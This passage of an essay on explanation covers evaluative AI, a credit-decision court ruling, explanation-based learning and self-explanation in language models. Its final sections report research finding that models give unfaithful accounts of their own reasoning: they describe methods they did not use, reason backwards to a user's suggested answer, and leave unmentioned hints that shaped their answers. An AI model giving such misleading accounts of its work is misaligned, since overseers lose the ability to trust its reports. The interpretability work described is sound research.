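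His criticism extends to the contrastive explanations he recommended earlier. A system that explains why it diagnosed melanoma instead of another condition gives evidence for melanoma and against the alternative. It leaves out the evidence against melanoma, so he calls this approach persuasive. He still thinks explanations should be contrastive, selective, causal and interactive, but he wants users to be able to compare any two options and see the evidence for and against each.

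Miller calls the new approach evaluative AI. His example is a program that helps a doctor identify a skin lesion. The program highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without recommending one. The doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, to see how well it fits. The program lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for this diagnosis, and its uneven shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. She can then look at the other two diagnoses in the same way before she decides.

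In Miller's approach, the doctor has to explain the patient's symptoms, rather than why the program's output was "melanoma". The program supplies evidence while she carries out the steps of abduction. It therefore helps her to explain something to herself, which is close to what the internal account implies a system should do. Miller supports the idea with Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better.

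Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the proposal to the test. They measured evidence with a formula that compares how common a feature is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

> Weight of evidence = log [P(feature if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(feature if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 60 per cent of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 15 per cent of others. Being very well built then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of a high price. If 20 per cent of expensive houses are old, compared with 50 per cent of others, age has a weight of log 0.4, or about −0.92. If the two features are independent, their weights can be added, giving 0.47. An old, very well-built house is therefore somewhat more likely to be expensive than an average one,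 and the user can see that the evidence is mixed.

In the experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation, much like the successful group in the food experiments. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

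| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence about the model's choice only | Evidence about every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The error score counts confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones. People who saw evidence about every price had the best score and took about 18 minutes, no longer than the others. Hiding the recommendation was not enough by itself. People who saw evidence about one unnamed option often ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell what it was evidence for. In the food experiments, the explanation pointed more clearly to the answer.

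The advantage probably depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with a recommendation, evidence about every price reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points but increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. If those figures were the same at any level of model accuracy, the two effects would cancel out for a model that was right about 76 per cent of the time. With a more accurate model, the recommendation would lead to fewer of these errors. But people might behave differently with a better model, and a doctor who is responsible for the outcome may have other reasons to want the evidence.

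Evidence can also mislead people when the system makes no recommendation. Le and colleagues gave the same task to a smaller group and asked them to explain their answers. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all the prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high. A designer who wanted to persuade people could get much the same result by choosing which evidence to show.

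Miller recommends this approach for fairly important decisions that people make only occasionally, have time to think about and must answer for. He accepts that it takes more effort, and that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier, but considers the effort worthwhile in fields such as medicine and law. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turns the proposal into a working tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

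### What a company owes the person it turns down

Someone who has been refused credit wants to know why and whether the company made a mistake. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what explanation such a person is entitled to. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer failed an automated credit check. European data protection law gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

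The Court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

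That suggestion is close to Miller's 2018 advice. The customer expected the company to accept her, so acceptance is the obvious foil, and the explanation cites the few facts that would have made the difference. But the words "actually applied" rule out replacing the true explanation with a more convincing one. The law needs explanations to be both understandable and true because the right to them is meant to help people contest decisions. A customer can't contest a formula she doesn't understand, and contesting a reason that played no part in the decision would waste her time.

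An explanation can meet both conditions and still leave out something important. "We would have accepted you if you had earned €200 more a month" may be true and clear. It may also be true that the company would have accepted her if she had lived at a different address, and she would have much better grounds to challenge the use of her address. A company that chooses which difference to mention can therefore influence what its customers complain about without saying anything false. If a company wants to keep its methods secret, the Court said, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which will weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

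An inspector examining such a case has to check whether the explanation is faithful to the model and whether the customer understood it. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, proposes that designers keep a record of the evidence about a model, including its source and limitations, and link each statement in the explanation to that evidence. The inspector could use the record to trace the sentence about €200 to the calculation behind it. Zhong points out that describing an explanation this way doesn't establish that it is faithful to the model, or that anyone has understood it. To find out whether the customer understood, the inspector would have to ask her a question that the letter didn't answer, such as whether paying off a loan would have helped.

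## Can a machine learn by explaining?

In the systems described so far, a program explains and a person may learn from it. In the 1980s, some computer scientists built programs that constructed explanations to improve their own performance, whether or not anyone read them. To learn what a cup is, most learning programs of the time needed many examples, which they searched for common features. People can sometimes learn from a single example if they understand why it is an example. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) set out a general method for programs to do the same. In their method, the program must be able to "explain to itself" why the example belongs to the concept, and the explanation is a proof.

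### A box on a table

Their first example is about when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program starts with four things:

| | In the stacking example |
|---|---|
| A goal | It is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. |
| One example | A red box sits safely on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. |
| Background rules | Weight is volume times density. One object is lighter than another if it weighs less. An end table weighs 5 unless there is other information. |
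| A usability condition | The learned rule may mention only features that descriptions of examples contain, such as volume and colour, and simple comparisons such as "less than". |

The program can't apply the goal directly, because the description of the box and table doesn't say which is lighter or whether the table is fragile. It therefore looks for a proof that the example meets the goal:

> The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1.
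> The other object is an end table, so it weighs 5.
> 0.1 is less than 5, so the box is lighter than the table.
> So it is safe to stack the box on the table.

The proof doesn't mention the colours of the objects or who owns them, so the program can ignore those features. It then has to find out how far the remaining details could change without spoiling the proof. It does this by working backwards from the goal. Stacking x on y is safe if x is lighter than y, which holds if x weighs less than y. The weight of x is its volume times its density, and the weight of y is 5 if y is an end table. The result is a general rule:

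> If y is an end table, and the volume of x times its density is less than 5, then it is safe to stack x on y.

An object with a volume of 10 and a density of 0.3 weighs 3, so the rule covers it. The rule doesn't cover an object with the same density and twice the volume, because that object weighs 6.

Some earlier programs skipped the backward step and replaced every particular in the proof with a blank. That works in some cases, but here it would also replace the 5, which has to stay because it comes from the background rule about end tables. The weight of 0.1 can vary because it belongs to this particular box.

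A program that learned by comparison would have struggled to find this rule, which follows directly from the proof. Such programs usually try simple features first, and a great many features are simpler than "volume times density is less than 5".

The new rule is narrower than the goal and doesn't cover a sturdy desk, because the proof never used the part of the goal about fragility. It is also only as reliable as the background rules. If an end table weighs 2 but the program hasn't been given that weight, the rule will approve a box that weighs 4, even though the box is heavier.

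### Where the explanation comes from

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, replied in the next issue of the same journal with six criticisms. One was that the method didn't specify how the program gets its explanation. The program could search for a proof itself, or watch someone else solve a problem and work out why the solution succeeded.

They imagine a program that knows a good deal of physics and whose goal is to turn electricity into light. Without help, it would need a search as long as Edison's, and it might arrive at the neon tube. The hint "try tungsten" makes the search much easier and makes the program much more likely to arrive at the ordinary light bulb. If the program can watch an expert make a bulb, it only has to work out why each step was necessary, which is far easier than thinking of the steps. But it may also copy the expert's wasteful habits, unless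 it knows a better method and uses it instead.

DeJong and Mooney point out that the stacking program has outside help too, since someone supplies the details of an example. So even though the program explains with no audience, another person may have contributed to the explanation.

They also show how an explanation can help when the program has learned something false. In another of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, adapted from a program by Patrick Winston, a cup is anything liftable, stable and open at the top. The method learns from one cup that a light object with a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that points upwards is a cup. Winston's program had used suitcases to connect handles with lifting. If someone puts a suitcase handle over the top of a cup, the result is a small pail, which anyone can lift but is hard to drink from while holding the handle.

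Adding "people can drink from it" to the definition would not be enough, because a handle that is fine for lifting may interfere with drinking. Checking for every such conflict in advance would take a program far too long. DeJong and Mooney suggest that it should wait until a cup fails, then go back through the proof to find the step responsible, in this case the position of the handle. They knew of no program that did this at the time. Their proposal gives a reason to keep an explanation after using it, since a program that stored only the finished rule would have no record of what the rule depended on.

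### Did the program learn anything?

The stacking rule follows from rules that the program already had, so one might object that the program has learned nothing. Dietterich (1986) makes this objection precise in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*. He uses Allen Newell's idea of describing a computer system purely by what it knows, ignoring how long it takes to compute anything. On this description, a system knows everything that follows from what it has been told, so someone who has just heard the rules of chess already knows how to play perfectly.

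Dietterich applies this to LEX2, a program that learned which steps to try when solving integrals. It began with all the standard operations and, given enough time, could solve any integral those operations could solve. Practice made it faster, but a description of its knowledge would have been the same before and after.

Mitchell and colleagues give another example of this kind, in which their method uses one solved integral, that of 7x², to work out when it is useful to move a constant outside the integral. The answer includes integrals of any constant times a power of x, except the power −1, because the next step of the solution adds one to the power and divides by the result, which for −1 would mean dividing by zero. This exception can be found from the proof but not from 7x² alone. Still, the exception was part of the integration rules, so on Dietterich's description it was part of the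 program's knowledge from the start.

The same puzzle arises for human learning by thinking. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated Lombrozo's solution, which is that learning can mean putting what one knows into a usable form. They say that if the learned rule did not have to be usable, the original goal would already be a correct answer and "there would be nothing to learn". Whether a rule is usable depends on who will apply it and to what task. They add that a program may become slower if its new rules depend on features that take a long time to check.

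Dietterich distinguishes improving performance from acquiring knowledge but counts both as learning, so he accepts that LEX2 learns. But he finds his analysis unsatisfying when he applies it to people, because it implies that a chess grandmaster knows no more about chess than a beginner who has read the rules. He suggests dividing the grandmaster into two parts. One part knows the rules and could in principle search through every game. The other is a store of good and bad positions that grows over years of study. We could say the same of Ruth, who had the facts about her oven clock all along but gained a conclusion she could act on.

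Under Dietterich's classification, Ruth's discovery also differs from the robot experiments. He contrasts LEX2 with programs that go beyond their evidence. Suppose such a program learns that a small red square and a big black circle are pretty, and that a small black circle is not. It may conclude that everything big or red is pretty. The evidence fits "everything big or square" equally well, so the program had no information that could justify choosing the first rule.

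The people who decided that glorps have pointy feet made a leap of this kind, because what is true of eight robots may not be true of the ninth. The time on Ruth's clock, by contrast, followed from what she already knew. "Learning by explaining" therefore covers two processes with different risks. A program that learns by proof will go wrong only if its rules or facts are wrong, while someone who looks for a pattern can go wrong even with accurate facts, as the participants with the misleading vehicles did.

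### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

Most explanation-based learning programs needed explanations only to recognise examples of a concept and to search for solutions more efficiently. In *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, Leake (1991) argues that explainers have many other purposes and that no explanation is best for all of them.

In one of his examples, a company goes bankrupt after bad management and high taxes, either of which would have been enough to ruin it. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can lower taxes but can't replace a company's managers, so the explanation about taxes is more useful to her. A shareholder in another company, in a state with low taxes, should pay more attention to the explanation about management. Both explanations are true, so neither person can choose between them by asking which is truer.

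Leake goes on to a company that promises not to dismiss anyone and then, according to rumour, plans to lay off a fifth of its workers. People affected by the layoffs need different explanations:

| Who is explaining | What they want | An explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A worker who has lost her job | Warning before it happens again | The company cut costs because its share price was falling |
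| A local politician | To get the workers rehired | Taxes were too high |
| A worker who still has his job | To prevent more layoffs | Without a union, workers had a contract that gave them no security |
| The manager responsible | To avoid blame | An outside expert helped shape the decision |

Leake's program ACCEPTER judges explanations in this way. It processes about 20 simple stories about surprising events. A user selects an explanation and tells the program what the explanation is for. If the purpose is to predict similar events, ACCEPTER checks that the causes make the event likely, that they occur early enough to give warning, that at least one of them is unusual, and that someone could find out about them. For example, a racehorse called Swale died unexpectedly, and one explanation was that a race had been too much for a defective heart. An owner can't see such a defect in her other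 horses, but a vet can test for it with an electrocardiogram, so the explanation could help the owner predict similar deaths.

When the purpose is to predict another explosion like the Challenger disaster, ACCEPTER rejects the launch as a cause to cite, since every shuttle flight begins with one. It accepts the cold weather, which was unusual and gave NASA time to postpone. But if the purpose is to let an astronaut prevent another explosion, the launch is useful to mention, because the astronaut can refuse to take part.

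Hilton chose between causes of the same disaster by asking what a questioner wanted to know. In Leake's account, explanations vary in a similar way with what explainers want for themselves. So the fact that good explanations depend on context is not, by itself, evidence for the social account. A worker wondering alone why she lost her job also has to choose among many causes, and she can use her own plans to decide which ones matter.

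A false explanation can also suit an explainer's purpose. Leake describes a scene in the film *Breaking Away* in which a used car dies during a test drive, and the salesman says he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake, and that this car hates expensive petrol. This suits him much better than the truth because it excuses the car and makes it sound cheap to run. The risk is greater when the explainer wants to influence someone else. The dismissed worker would gain nothing by deceiving herself about the share price, because she would then get no warning of the next layoffs.

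ACCEPTER shows that a program can apply such standards, but it doesn't choose its own purposes. Leake left it to later research to work out how a system could get from a surprising event to a reason for explaining it.

### One proof for the program and its user

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers also built expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to questions such as what disease a patient has. Users of an early one, MYCIN, could ask how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed a proof trace, a record of its deductions.

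A trace of this kind is also the starting point for explanation-based learning. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) notes that a program produces the explanation for learning in exactly the same way as if a user had asked for it. The four lines about the box could therefore serve a social purpose, by giving a user the reason for a piece of advice, and an internal one, by giving the program a new rule.

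The program would probably learn more from the proof than the user would. It can generalise the proof because it has access to the rules behind each line. Gilbert argues that a user who sees only the trace has to do the same generalising, and can't unless she already knows a lot about the rules. If she reads that the table weighs 5, she can't tell whether that is a fact about this table or a default the program uses for all end tables. She might follow the advice about the box and still not know what else she can put on the table.

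Proof traces had other faults as explanations for people. They tended to be repetitive and include arithmetic that nobody had asked about, and they were the same regardless of what the user already knew. A 1980 program called BLAH improved on this by leaving out steps the user was assumed to know and breaking up complicated explanations.

A trace was even less help when a user wanted to know why the program had not reached some other conclusion, because it recorded only the rules that had applied, not the ones that had failed to. Even a complete record would contain an indefinite number of reasons why something was not so, nearly all of them irrelevant. Answering Miller's question about the spider and the beetle requires picking out the relevant ones. A proof is enough for a program that needs to generalise, but a listener with a particular foil in mind needs someone to select the relevant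 parts.

### Explanations as training material

A neural network learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs improve. It has no list of rules from which it could construct a proof, so researchers have to turn explanations into something that this process of adjustment can use. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that artificial agents learned better when they were trained to predict explanations. That year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a method that retrains a language model on the reasoning it wrote before answering correctly.

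STaR is closer to the internal account, because the model that produces the explanations is also the one that improves. But it keeps any rationale that leads to the right answer, including one that got there by luck or one that nobody else could follow.

*What Does It Mean to Explain?*, a preprint that compares human and machine learning, argues that current training methods lack some of the most ordinary kinds of explanation. If a pupil mistakes a glorp for a drent, a teacher can tell her to look at the feet, or remind her of the rule about pointy ones. According to the preprint, neither kind of correction has a widely adopted equivalent in neural network training. Experiments like Lampinen's don't refute this claim, because it is about common practice.

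### Rewarding a teacher for what the student gains

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, judge explanations by how much they help another model. They start from a weakness in reinforcement learning. A model receives a reward only when it solves a problem, so one that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Researchers also often use the successful models as teachers, training other models to imitate their written reasoning. But they have rewarded those teachers for solving problems, not for explaining solutions well.

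Cetin and colleagues, who work at the Japanese company Sakana AI, give their teacher model both the problem and the solution. Its task is to write an explanation that connects them, much as a schoolteacher can use the answers at the back of the book. They then feed the explanation to a student model and calculate a reward:

> Reward = S − λK
> S = average log p + α × lowest log p
> K = average D + α × largest D

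Here p is the probability that the student model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of the correct solution, given the problem and the explanation. S is therefore high when the explanation makes the solution probable under the student model. D measures how much the two models' predictions differ at each token of the explanation, using the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence. K is high when the explanation contains steps that the student model would have given low probability. The number α sets the weight of the extreme values, and λ sets the weight of K.

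The "lowest" term stops the teacher from neglecting one part of the solution. Suppose a solution has two tokens and α is 1. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average log is −1.20 and the lowest is −2.30, so S is −3.50. If the student gives each a probability of 0.3, the average and the lowest are both −1.20, so S is −2.40, which is better.

K stops the teacher from simply giving away the answer. One of the problems asks for the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is zero or more. The solution is every number from 4 upwards. A teacher model could begin by stating this, and the student model would then find the solution almost certain. But the teacher could only write that sentence so confidently because it had seen the solution, and the student had not. A better explanation notes that the expression equals 4 when x is zero and grows as x grows. With invented scores and λ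 set to 1, the comparison might look like this:

| | S | K | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer at once | −0.1 | 4.0 | −4.1 |
| Works towards it in steps | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

For each problem, the teacher model writes 64 explanations, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. This brings the method close to Harding and colleagues' formula, which measures how good an explanation is by how much better the listener does with it than without it. Cetin and colleagues don't subtract how well the student model would do with no explanation, but that figure would be the same for all 64, so it would cancel out when the method compares each score with the average.

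To test the result, they trained new student models on the explanations and gave them problems from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion and whose explanations another model had tidied up. The table shows average scores on three tests:

| What the student model trained on | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
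|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 explanations from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.4% | 65.6% |
| 1,000 explanations from the small teacher | 47.4% | 71.4% |
| 17,000 explanations from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| 17,000 explanations from the small teacher | 49.5% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did better every time, even with students much larger than itself. But with 17,000 explanations the differences are modest. One of the tests has only 30 problems, and there the small teacher's advantage was one problem for each size of student. The small teacher was also briefly trained at the start on a public set of explanations derived from DeepSeek-R1, so its ability came partly from the model it was compared with.

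Another comparison separates explaining from solving more clearly. Cetin and colleagues trained a second teacher of the same size in the usual way, by rewarding correct answers. They trained student models on explanations from one teacher or the other, and then with reinforcement learning. Students of the ordinary teacher scored 38.6 per cent, slightly below the 39.2 per cent the model scored before any of this training. Tidying up the ordinary teacher's explanations raised the score to 43.9 per cent, while students of the new teacher scored 50.5 per cent. This suggests that learning to solve problems doesn't automatically teach a model to explain them usefully. However, the new teacher was given the solutions when it wrote its explanations, so the reward was not the only difference.

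The best evidence for the reward itself comes from a test that Cetin and colleagues ran before the teacher's reinforcement learning began. They had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student model on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better, with a correlation above 0.89. The reward therefore seems to measure something that matters for later learning, not just how well a student can predict a solution it has practically been told.

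The teacher's skill also carried over to a puzzle it had not trained on, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A student trained on the teacher's explanations of solved puzzles did better than a model that had practised the puzzle with reinforcement learning. Here too, the teacher had the solutions to the practice puzzles, while the other model got feedback only on whether its attempts were right.

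This training applies the social account's standard, because it rewards an explanation for its effect on the explainee. The penalty for unexpected steps resembles Hilton's advice to fit an explanation to what the listener knows. But the exchange is much simpler than a conversation, since the student model that scores the explanations doesn't learn during the teacher's training and can't ask about a step. Cetin and colleagues suggest training the two together in future, so that the teacher could adapt as the student improved. The student is also a language model, so an explanation that raises the probability it assigns to a solution might do little for a person.

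Their experiments tested the students, so they don't show whether the teacher learned any mathematics by explaining it. But they do propose that one model could play both parts, writing explanations with the solutions in view and then training on those explanations until it could solve problems without seeing the solutions. That would be much like what Chi's physics students did, since a worked example also provides the solution and leaves the student to explain how to reach it.

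## Does a model's stated explanation match what happens inside it?

Cetin and colleagues' teacher model wrote useful explanations of solutions. It had been given the solutions, so its explanations could not be a record of how it found them. But when a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the reply reads like a record of how the chatbot reached that answer.

People's explanations of their own behaviour raise the same problem. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what produced their choices, so they name a plausible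 cause. An onlooker could do this equally well, and in several studies onlookers named much the same causes as the people who had made the choices.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can look inside a language model directly, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with the shoppers they studied. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. They replaced parts of it with a more readable substitute, whose units often correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced which units influenced which others. They then suppressed some of the same ideas in the original model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the tracing.

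When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how children learn to add at school. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two routes as before.

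Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Training adjusted its internal numbers until its sums came out right, and no one chose the resulting method. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and people who explain addition in writing usually describe carrying. The model's account, like the shoppers' accounts of the stockings, therefore gives a cause that would be plausible for someone else.

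The example shows that a model can describe a method it didn't use, but it covers only one sum and one fairly old model, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### A false explanation that predicts well

A stated explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output. Simulatability is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model will do with new inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) illustrates simulatability with the explanation "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". If this explanation is accurate, a user can predict that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer one about making poison. The rule is bad, but the explanation is useful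 because it lets the user predict the model's mistakes.

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without being faithful to how the model produces them. Someone who believes that Claude carried the one will correctly predict that it answers 75 when asked to add 47 and 28. The explanation is unfaithful, but it predicts every sum the model gets right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) would class it as behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same outputs as the model, but not explanatorily faithful, because its steps differ from the model's. Conversely, a printout of every number in the model's calculation would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could predict anything from it.

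The difference may matter when the model makes a mistake. Someone who forgets to carry the one will answer 85. If the model's rough estimate came out at 101 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, which forgetting to carry would not produce. A wrong account of the method can therefore predict ordinary cases well and fail on unusual ones, which are often the cases people most want to predict.

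### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Claude explained its addition after it had answered, so the explanation can't have helped it find the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can use it as scratch paper, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. On a long problem, the model may need to write out the steps to reach the answer. But it can also write steps that lead up to an answer it already has.

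Lindsey and colleagues found both. When a problem required the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 and went on from there. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily work out, and then multiplication by 5. The user said that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Tracing showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to his answer. (The true value, taking the angle in radians, is about 0.76.)

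Both chains look like calculations when written out. The researchers could also tell them apart without looking inside the model, by changing the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever the user had suggested. In the square root problem, the model always calculated 8 and ended at the right answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

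A more general test is to alter the chain of thought itself. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, inserted mistakes into them or paraphrased them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. If cutting off the second half of the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that half. The result for inserted mistakes is harder to interpret, since a model that depends on its reasoning might correct the mistake.

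Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain of thought can leave out something that influenced that answer. To test for this, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a note that the answer is B. They ask the question with and without the hint, and when the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They reported in 2025 that the models often failed to mention hints they had used. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, in which three reasoning models were considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, but that test covered only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

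Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in answers to pairs of contradictory questions. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives different reasoning for each answer, at least one of those explanations probably isn't what produced the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

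### Training a model to report on itself

If a model explains itself badly because it learned to explain by imitating people, training it on facts about its own workings might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using experiments whose results they could check. In one, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The model has to predict whether its answer will change, and if so, to what. In another, the model sees a multiple-choice question with a hint and has to predict what it would answer without the hint.

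The researchers trained two models to make these predictions about the original Qwen3-8B. One was a copy of Qwen3-8B, and the other was Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of about the same size. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

| Who predicted Qwen3-8B's answers | After replacing internal activity | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to predict | 64.0% | 83.4% |
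| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half of them. With training, it predicted its own answers much better than the other model predicted them. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, by contrast, seemed to know no more about their choices than an onlooker would.

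The advantage may come from the explainer being similar to the model it explains, rather than being the same model. In a third task, the models described what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represented. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0 out of 100, and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues also found that much larger models weren't necessarily better. They suggest that an explainer does well when its internal activity resembles that of the model it is explaining.

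These reports are also fairly simple. Predicting that an answer would change without the hint is useful, but it is a more limited ability than describing how the hint led to the answer.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Researchers can measure simulatability without examining the model's internals. They show a judge a question and the model's answer, ask the judge to predict the model's answer to a related question, and then ask again after showing the judge the model's explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets up such a test by changing the question about a fixed passage. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human and model judges, and notes that an explanation may make little difference because the judges were already predicting well without it.

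Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for this by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

> Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If judges are right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation and 85 per cent with one, they have gained 5 points out of a possible 20, so the normalised gain is 25 per cent.

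The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about people described by a few facts. For example, a model might say whether a patient has heart disease and why. Five other language models, acting as judges, would then predict its answer for a patient who differed in one or two of those facts. Every model's explanations helped the judges predict its answers. The normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the judges' mistakes.

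The explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were more capable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. A simpler possibility is that the explanations could reflect a model's habits without reporting how it reached its answer. For example, a model that gives a lot of weight to age when it diagnoses heart disease may also tend to cite age when it explains a diagnosis, even if it has no access to how it made that diagnosis.

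Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five judges made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would continue straight again.

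That example suggests a model concealing a socially unacceptable preference, but the wider results mostly don't. When models estimated people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

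Mayne and colleagues' measure, which they call a test of faithfulness, tests simulatability, or whether an explanation helps a judge predict the model's answers. The explanation "I carried the one" would earn a positive score because it would help a judge who couldn't add, even if the model had added some other way. The measure is more informative about unfaithful explanations, since an explanation that leads every judge to the wrong prediction has probably left out something that mattered to the model's answer.

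Their questions had two possible answers and came from tidy sets of data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and tried to find its causes by editing the user's prompt. In one conversation, a user asked the model Gemma 3 to explain a program containing this function:

> randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

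randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic. This explanation covers which features of the prompt matter and not the steps inside the model, but a programmer could use it straight away.

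Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this judge could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of judge models from two other companies.

This is surprising, since the tools read the activity that produces the behaviour. One reason seems to be that they list what is present without showing what depends on what. A description of Gemma's activity might mention parameter names and a range of numbers. But among the edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions identified one thing as the cause of the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. As with Miller's bare display of causes, the reader still has to produce the explanation. The judge could also only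 read the internal activity, not change it, so the result doesn't count against methods like the one Lindsey and colleagues used on addition.

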